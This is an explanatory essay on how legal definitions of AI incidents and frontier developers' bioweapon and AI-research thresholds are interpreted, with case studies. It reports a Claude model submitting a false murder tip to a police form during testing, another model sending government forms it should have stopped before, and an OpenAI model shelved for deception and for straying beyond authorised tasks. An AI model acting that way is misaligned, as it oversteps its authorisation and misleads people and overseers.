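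The OECD's definition of an AI incident has almost the same structure but a lower threshold. It includes any injury, any disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to communities. If an AI system shuts down a power station and engineers repair it within a week, the OECD would count this as an incident, but the EU might not because the disruption was reversible. The OECD also defines an AI *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

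California's SB 53 uses a much narrower term, "critical safety incident". This covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls is covered too, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's law builds on California's and uses the same term.

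DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says that many of the terms in the EU's wording are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticised the confusion. For example, the EU definition of a serious incident applies the word "serious" to every kind of harm except infringements of fundamental rights. On a literal reading, one unlawful loan rejection would be a serious incident, but a minor injury would not.

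The Act also limits what some companies have to report under it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, makers of AI medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, because other EU law already covers injuries from devices. The same applies to providers of listed high-risk systems, perhaps including the bank, that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. A count of Article 73 reports could therefore leave out many deaths that meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which would make it a poor measure of how often AI kills people.

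### Does the EU duty apply yet?

The compliance officer could find two answers about when Article 73 takes effect. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing after EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on the delay, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules and said those rules would start in December 2027 or August 2028.

Both answers make some sense. The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter but did not change the start date of Article 73, which is in the ninth. However, Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high risk are in one of the postponed sections. The duty therefore seems to be in force but does not clearly apply to any system. Many systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will also be exempt from the Act unless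 their makers significantly change the design.

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission issued only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The Commission wants its approach to fit the OECD's reporting framework, which should make records easier to compare. Even so, two competent lawyers could read the Act today and give the bank different advice about whether it must report anything.

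The omnibus didn't postpone Article 55. According to the law firm act legal, the article requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. The bank has this duty only if it builds such a model.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about one of the cases, although it had none. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to another government website when it should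 have stopped before sending them.

The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after Claude had sent it. Anthropic called the impact of such unintended actions minimal. The police said that their "cases involve real victims, grieving families" and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both could be right, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the police were also objecting to the delay.

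The tip almost certainly didn't trigger Article 73. Providers report to the authorities of the EU country where an incident happened, and this one happened in Pennsylvania. The model also wasn't being used for any of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk. The tip arguably meets the first part of the definition of a serious incident, which requires an incident or malfunction. The law firm Hunton notes that, under the Commission's draft guidance, this may include "unexpected behaviors", which describes the tip well. But the definition also requires one of the four harmful results, and none seems to have followed.

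Article 55 leaves more room for doubt because it doesn't limit reports to incidents inside the EU. However, it covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if their training used more than a set amount of computing power. Outsiders can't easily check whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, qualifies. This probably doesn't matter here, since Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident and the tip still had no harmful result.

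California's definition does not cover this case either. Nobody died or was injured, and Claude misled the police rather than its developer. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model under the state's computing power threshold. New York's duty had not started in July, and the result would probably have been the same if it had.

The OECD's definitions come closest to covering the event. It looks like an AI hazard, because a false tip could plausibly lead detectives to question or arrest an innocent person. The event is harder to classify as an incident. Wasting police time and upsetting a victim's family arguably harms a community, but the definition sets no minimum level of harm, and an ignored tip may have upset nobody until the news came out.

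Suppose instead that an officer had believed the tip and a suspect had been badly hurt during an arrest. Claude would have behaved the same way, but the event would now be an OECD incident, and in an EU country it could also meet the definition of a serious incident. It might even count in California, if a court accepted that Anthropic had lost control of the model. The label therefore depends on what the police did after Claude pressed "submit". NASA learned too little from foam strikes that happened to do no serious damage, and an AI company could likewise learn too little from its failures if it recorded only those that hurt someone.

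None of these deadlines fully addresses the police's complaint. The EU's 15 days start when a company becomes aware of an incident and California's when it discovers one, while New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that one has occurred. A company that takes two months to notice a reportable event therefore still has the full reporting period ahead of it. The police counted from the day the tip arrived. Companies that want to meet that standard need to look for such events, for example by checking every form a model submits during a test.

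The EU's rule creates a further problem when one company builds a system and another uses it. The builder has to report an incident, but the time limit can start when the user becomes aware of it. If the bank bought its loan system, a clerk who reads a complaint might start the time limit without realising it. The clerk and the supplier therefore need the same understanding of what counts as an incident, or at least a rule that the clerk forwards every complaint about the system.

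### Working out the meaning in a sandbox

People who read a vague legal requirement differently can settle its meaning by working through a real system together. An AI regulatory sandbox gives them a place to do this. In a sandbox, a public authority supervises a company for a limited time while the company develops or tests an AI system. Every EU country has to set up at least one sandbox.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers can't remove all legal uncertainty in advance and shouldn't try to. Lawmakers write a general duty, standards bodies turn it into detailed requirements, and engineers turn those into tests. At each step, someone may discover that an earlier one made little sense. If regulators fix every meaning too early, they lose the chance to learn from this. The paper still favours legal certainty in the long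 run, and defends uncertainty only within reasonable limits.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues borrow Lee's idea of *boundary negotiating artefacts*, documents or tools that people use to work out a common meaning they don't yet have. In a sandbox, the bank's engineer might bring error rates for each group of applicants and its lawyer a list of past discrimination cases. The regulator could ask what error rate would make the bank withdraw the system. They might leave with an agreed test and threshold, which none of them could have taken directly from the Act. This argument for sandboxes is good but theoretical, because Deckenbrunnen and colleagues reason from the Act and from sociology and do not measure whether people in a sandbox come to agree.

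Several of the same researchers have since designed a tool for such meetings, described in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026). The tool includes a catalogue of tests and guides users through matching each legal requirement to something they can measure. Users then run the tests, view the results on a shared dashboard and produce a report. The researchers stress that people still have to interpret the numbers together. For example, 99% accuracy in detecting objects may be fine for a security camera but is far too low for a self-driving car looking for pedestrians.

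The tool was developed over three rounds of design with potential users, and a qualitative evaluation was left for later. So it is too early to say whether the tool helps an engineer and a regulator reach the same interpretation or only helps them produce a tidier report.

Sandboxes could also create new disagreements. Landa-Oregi and colleagues say that the supervising authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. They also cite a European Parliament warning that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. Two banks could then leave sandboxes in two countries with different thresholds for the same legal requirement, each set with an authority's help. The requirement would mean different things in the two countries, even though the participants in each sandbox agreed on its meaning.

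### Legal terms that software can read

Software can't use a term such as "risk" unless somebody specifies how it relates to other terms. An *ontology* does this by listing concepts and the links between them in a format that computers can process. Golpayegani and colleagues built two for the EU AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 basic concepts, such as "risk source" and "AI user". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower concepts, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

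AIRO deals with the conflict between ISO and the Act by separating a risk's *consequence* from its *impact*. A consequence is the direct outcome and its effect on objectives, while an impact is what that outcome does to people, society or the environment. For the bank, the consequence of an error might be a lost customer and the impact a family that can't buy a home. Someone searching the bank's records should therefore be able to find every system with an impact on applicants, even if the consequence for the bank was small. AIRO also defines risk in terms of possible harm, leaving out the good outcomes that ISO includes.

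The researchers also found that five facts describe the high-risk uses on the Act's list: the system's field of use, its purpose, its capability, who uses it and who is subject to it. If the bank enters these facts, a program can check them against the list. Other groups, including Nokia Bell Labs, have taken up this idea.

Testing so far mainly shows that the ontologies work as software. Automated checks looked for logical contradictions and common design mistakes. The researchers then used AIRO and VAIR to describe one invented system and two real ones: Uber's identity check and VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers could raise VioGén's score if they thought it was too low, but an external audit found that they mostly trusted it despite warning signs. AIRO can record over-reliance on a system as a risk, but only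 after somebody has noticed it.

People use the ontologies. Of 63 works that cited an earlier paper on AIRO, 22 reused AIRO, and 8 of 58 did the same with VAIR. A group that maintains a data protection vocabulary has also added many of their terms after debating them. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, also asked people how useful they found "AI Cards", a summary format based on AIRO. These are signs of usefulness, but they don't show whether an engineer and a lawyer who described the same system separately would enter the same risks. Two people can disagree about whether a particular injury was serious, even if software stores "serious harm" consistently once somebody has chosen the term.

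### Do penalties make people agree?

The best argument for legal definitions is that they have consequences. If a company ignores its own risk list, perhaps nothing happens, but a large developer that fails to report an incident under California's law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives engineers and lawyers a reason to settle what "critical safety incident" means before one happens. The law also specifies who must report and by when, which companies' own risk forms often don't.

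Staff may learn to ask which label the regulator expects instead of how dangerous the system is. Penalties could encourage this because they make some labels much more expensive than others. Even without an outside regulator that could fine them, NASA's managers assigned an "action" for the foam loss from Atlantis when the stricter label could have delayed a launch. None of the work on AI law described here measures how staff classify systems or incidents once penalties apply, so there is little direct evidence for either effect.

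The worry seems more serious for "high risk" than for "serious incident". A provider that accepts the high-risk label takes on years of extra duties, and it helps to decide whether the label applies. If it thinks a system on the Act's list poses no significant risk, it can sometimes avoid the label by documenting its reasons and registering the system. Authorities may ask to see the reasons.

The omnibus also gives providers more influence over whether AI in their products is classed as high risk. Such a system can be high risk if it is a "safety component", and a part now counts as having a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce danger. Functions that only improve performance or convenience don't count, so a lift maker has a reason to describe its control software as a way to shorten waiting times. Some companies will probably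 try this, but the description might not be enough, because the definition still includes parts whose failure would endanger people.

Reporting an incident has lighter consequences. The provider has to investigate and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. But a first report under Article 73 can be incomplete, and the Commission says that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious lawyer may therefore report doubtful cases. This would protect the company but could overwhelm the authority with minor events.

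The Philadelphia tip is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Anthropic told the police and published an account of the event, although probably none of the reporting laws required it to. But a company whose staff logged only legally reportable events would have had no record of the tip. A factual record like Grinnell's notebooks would include it, and the compliance officer could check that record against each law, and again when a definition changes or a new law takes effect.

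## Danger thresholds at frontier AI developers

Some of the laws on AI incidents also require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, but mostly let them choose their own thresholds. In these frameworks, a developer names a dangerous ability, commits to testing new models for it, and describes the safeguards it will add once a model has it. This vocabulary ties labels to tests and actions more deliberately than any other risk vocabulary does.

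METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons, so comparing those thresholds is a good way to see whether the three developers mean the same thing.

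### Five levels for one danger

The main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The Google DeepMind definition below uses the September 2025 wording.

| Level | Who gets the help | What the model has to add | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
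| Anthropic, non-novel weapons ("CB-1") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and using it | Filters dangerous requests, controls access, pays people to find weaknesses, protects the model from theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons ("CB-2") | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, from design to use | Applies protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers |
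| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Adds safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody at all | The means to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or full production of a regulated or new one without human help | Adds safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, "Critical Capability Level" | People with low to medium resources | Enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Argues that the risk is acceptable and gets approval before general release |

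OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels. Google uses the word in the name of its main threshold in every domain, and its threshold for biological weapons is closer to what OpenAI calls "High". An official who read that a Google model had reached a critical level and an OpenAI model only a high one might think the Google model was more dangerous, even though both gave similar help to similar people. In April 2026, Google also added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, so a model can now reach a named level in those domains without reaching a critical one.

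The two highest levels do not match either. Suppose a model could help an experienced biologist develop a dangerous new virus, but still made mistakes that only a world-leading specialist would catch. That model might be Critical at OpenAI without crossing Anthropic's higher threshold. A model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated agent by itself would also be Critical at OpenAI, but it would fall under Anthropic's lower threshold because the agent isn't novel.

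The amount of "help" a model gives also depends on what people could have done without it. OpenAI measures its High level against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two companies with different baseline dates could therefore test the same model and report different amounts of help. Fixing a date is still sensible, because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a large enough increase to act on.

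The companies also differ in the harms they address. OpenAI's framework covers harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Anthropic's higher threshold covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than either. Anthropic notes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match legal requirements. It puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one category, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for biological and chemical threats. A compliance officer and a safety researcher at the same company could therefore each follow an official company document and mean different things.

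### What happens at the line, and who draws it

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a stricter set that it thinks the whole industry should take. For novel weapons, the stricter set would probably mean security good enough that even well-funded attackers were unlikely to steal the model or get round its safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the stricter set alone, because it worries that careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

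This position is defensible, and Anthropic explains it openly, but people can still misunderstand what the label does. An engineer who remembers the industry column may expect a model that crosses the higher threshold to stay unreleased until security is much better, while a product manager who remembers the company column may expect wider filters and a launch on schedule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, clearly separates the two kinds of commitment, but staff in a meeting may just say "CB-2" without specifying which one they mean.

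Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on its risk assessments. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Both bodies must approve an assessment first if the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The same two people propose changes to the policy, including its danger thresholds, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

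At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, reports in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an "appropriate corporate governance body" has to approve the case before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises Google's continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

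All three arrangements give somebody the authority to choose one action, as Annie Alexander did at the Berkeley museum. This prevents a stalemate when staff disagree, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the threshold in the same way, or that the person deciding hears from those who interpret it differently.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the higher biology threshold. The company already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, so the open question was whether the new model could substitute for a rare expert.

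Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model to produce scientific reports, which graders then scored. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

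Some of the results suggest that the model is a very capable assistant. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for earlier reports made with Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the 15-day estimate implies that the model made the work roughly seven times faster.

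However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Someone had to decide which results mattered more. The definition gives some guidance, because a world-leading specialist is valuable largely for knowing which ideas are new and will work, so a model that quickly produces infeasible plans isn't a substitute. The decision therefore looks reasonable, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees with it. But he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Nobody outside the company can say whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, or whether 40 days saved could have made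 up for a score of 3. He suspects that this method will not catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for a danger nobody has seen, because a numerical cutoff chosen too early might be based on the wrong measure, and staff could then treat a pass as proof of safety. However, it leaves the threshold only partly defined in operational terms. Anthropic has named the ability and gathered evidence about it, but people must still judge whether that evidence shows a model has the ability.

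Anthropic also had to use judgement for its previous model. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold "with some uncertainty". Some biology reviewers doubted that the model was more capable than Mythos 5, although *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card, assumed that it was. If experts can't agree on which of two models is more dangerous, they will find it hard to agree on whether each one crosses a threshold.

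### Who has to prove what

A developer can give a model a label because it has shown that the model is dangerous, or because it can't rule this out. Anthropic first used its stronger protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not established that the model met the threshold for biological weapons, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cyberattacks.

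With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was uncertain and left the higher label off. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since it may have been much more confident that the label was unnecessary than it was with Opus 4. But readers can't tell from "some uncertainty" how much doubt would have been enough to apply the label. A cautious biologist could apply it and an executive with a launch date could withhold it, even if they had the same doubt and agreed on the evidence and the definition. NASA's engineers faced this problem when they asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. A framework could reduce the problem by specifying the burden of proof as well as the threshold, for example by applying the label whenever reviewers see at least a 10% chance that the model qualifies.

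### When people go into the laboratory

The Mythos 5.2 exercise involved written reports, but writing a good plan is only part of making a biological weapon. A trial from the previous year shows how much the other parts can matter.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models' strong scores on written biology tests meant that the models could help beginners do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to have either internet access alone or internet access with AI models, then had them attempt, in a real laboratory, tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference well within what chance would produce.

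AI may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled the chance. So few people finished everything that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

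Developers often call the help that a model gives "uplift". The trial shows why people could disagree about whether these models provided it, even if each person used the word for something that had been measured. One might look at the models' scores on written tests and see expert knowledge that a novice could now use. Another might look at the completion rates and see no uplift. A third might look at the individual tasks and conclude that there was probably a little.

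The trial used models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date, so it provides little evidence about how much Mythos 5.2 could help a beginner. It also tested beginners, while the higher threshold concerns trained teams. An equivalent experiment for that threshold would have to give skilled scientists a hard but harmless design problem and let them build the result. This would be slow and expensive, and a company that releases models every few weeks would often have to decide before the results were available.

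Written tests are still useful for ruling out danger. A model that can't help anyone write a feasible plan is unlikely to help them carry one out, so the low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 are more informative than high scores would have been. But good written reports don't show that someone could build a working weapon, and failure by novices doesn't show that experts would fail too.

### One label, changing safeguards

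The lower biology label has visibly affected what customers can buy. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing legitimate biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos.

Developers can change the strength of those safeguards without changing the label. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many harmless requests were triggering them. The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Removing false alarms could leave the protection against weapons just as strong, and would clearly help ordinary biologists. But anyone who took the label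 to mean a fixed level of restriction would have been wrong.

The definition of the higher threshold has changed as well. Until May 2026, it was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic then changed it to require that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist. On this point the new threshold looks harder to reach, because replacing a specialist is harder than helping a team. Anthropic writes in its public change log that it "revises our threshold" to track the danger better. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described the same change as a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The new policy took effect on 26 May, two days before Anthropic published that card.

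The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to let a model through. The new wording is more specific, and a company may well notice faults in a definition when it has to apply it. But staff who had learned the old definition in April could still have been using it in June, and calling the change a "clarification" would have given them little reason to check.

### The model OpenAI did not release

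In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

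OpenAI held the model back even though it had a launch date, a product and competitors, which is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a launch. The company has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

"High" and "Critical", the capability thresholds at the centre of the Preparedness Framework, don't capture this kind of failure because they describe what a model is able to do, while an alignment test measures what it tends to do. A model can be capable of deception and rarely deceive anyone, or be quite weak and do so often. The standard that mattered here was therefore separate from those thresholds.

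Much less is known about how OpenAI reached the decision. Outsiders don't know what score the model needed, how far short it fell, or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results. They also don't know who made the final choice or whether anyone argued for launching anyway. Without these details, they can't tell whether the engineers, executives and safety staff all read the test results as a reason to stop, or disagreed about the danger until one person with enough authority settled it.

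A commercial team could also have wanted a delay for its own reasons, because a model that ignores limits on its task is a poor product for companies that want to trust it with their files. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and that failed only a test for some rare catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difference came from a better-behaved model and how much, if any, from a different standard.

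### Arguments in the open and room to manoeuvre

Supporters of these frameworks can point to disagreements that became visible because somebody had written down a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. An early version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic says readers noticed this was unclear. It could mean that AI systems improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant AI systems improving twice as fast.

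The current policy includes a worked example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). An engineer and an executive could still disagree about whether this had happened, but they would be using the same definition of doubling.

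People outside the company have used the definition to challenge its decisions. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement on biology but disagrees that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold for AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That figure may not measure the same thing as the threshold, but the threshold's factor of two gives both sides a specific number to argue about. The biology threshold has no such number, which may be one reason the debate about it is vaguer. Even so, an outside group, MCNAIR, was able to examine the evidence for the previous model in its *Review of the CB risk determination*.

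Sceptics also have a good case. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, some of which changed what a threshold meant. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers the framework covers, a decision Mowshowitz criticises in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

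Revisions are not evidence of bad faith, since models change quickly and a company that kept a faulty definition for consistency would keep applying the wrong rule. Anthropic also publishes its changes, so a careful reader can see what changed. But phrases such as "significantly help" and "sufficiently minimise" let people agree to a framework before they agree on how it applies to a particular case. They may discover their differences only when a finished model is waiting for release, when disagreement is most disruptive.

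The written thresholds clearly help outsiders disagree with developers in public. It is much harder to tell whether they do the same for engineers, executives and compliance staff inside the companies. Even outsiders who test the models see only part of the process. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, but not its biology capabilities, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

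Anthropic's policy gives employees ways to object. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the company's risk reports without redactions. Until July 2026, the policy promised those full reports to all staff with regular clearance. The public can read the rule and see that it changed, but can't see whether any of the recipients thought Mythos 5.2 was on the wrong side of the danger threshold.
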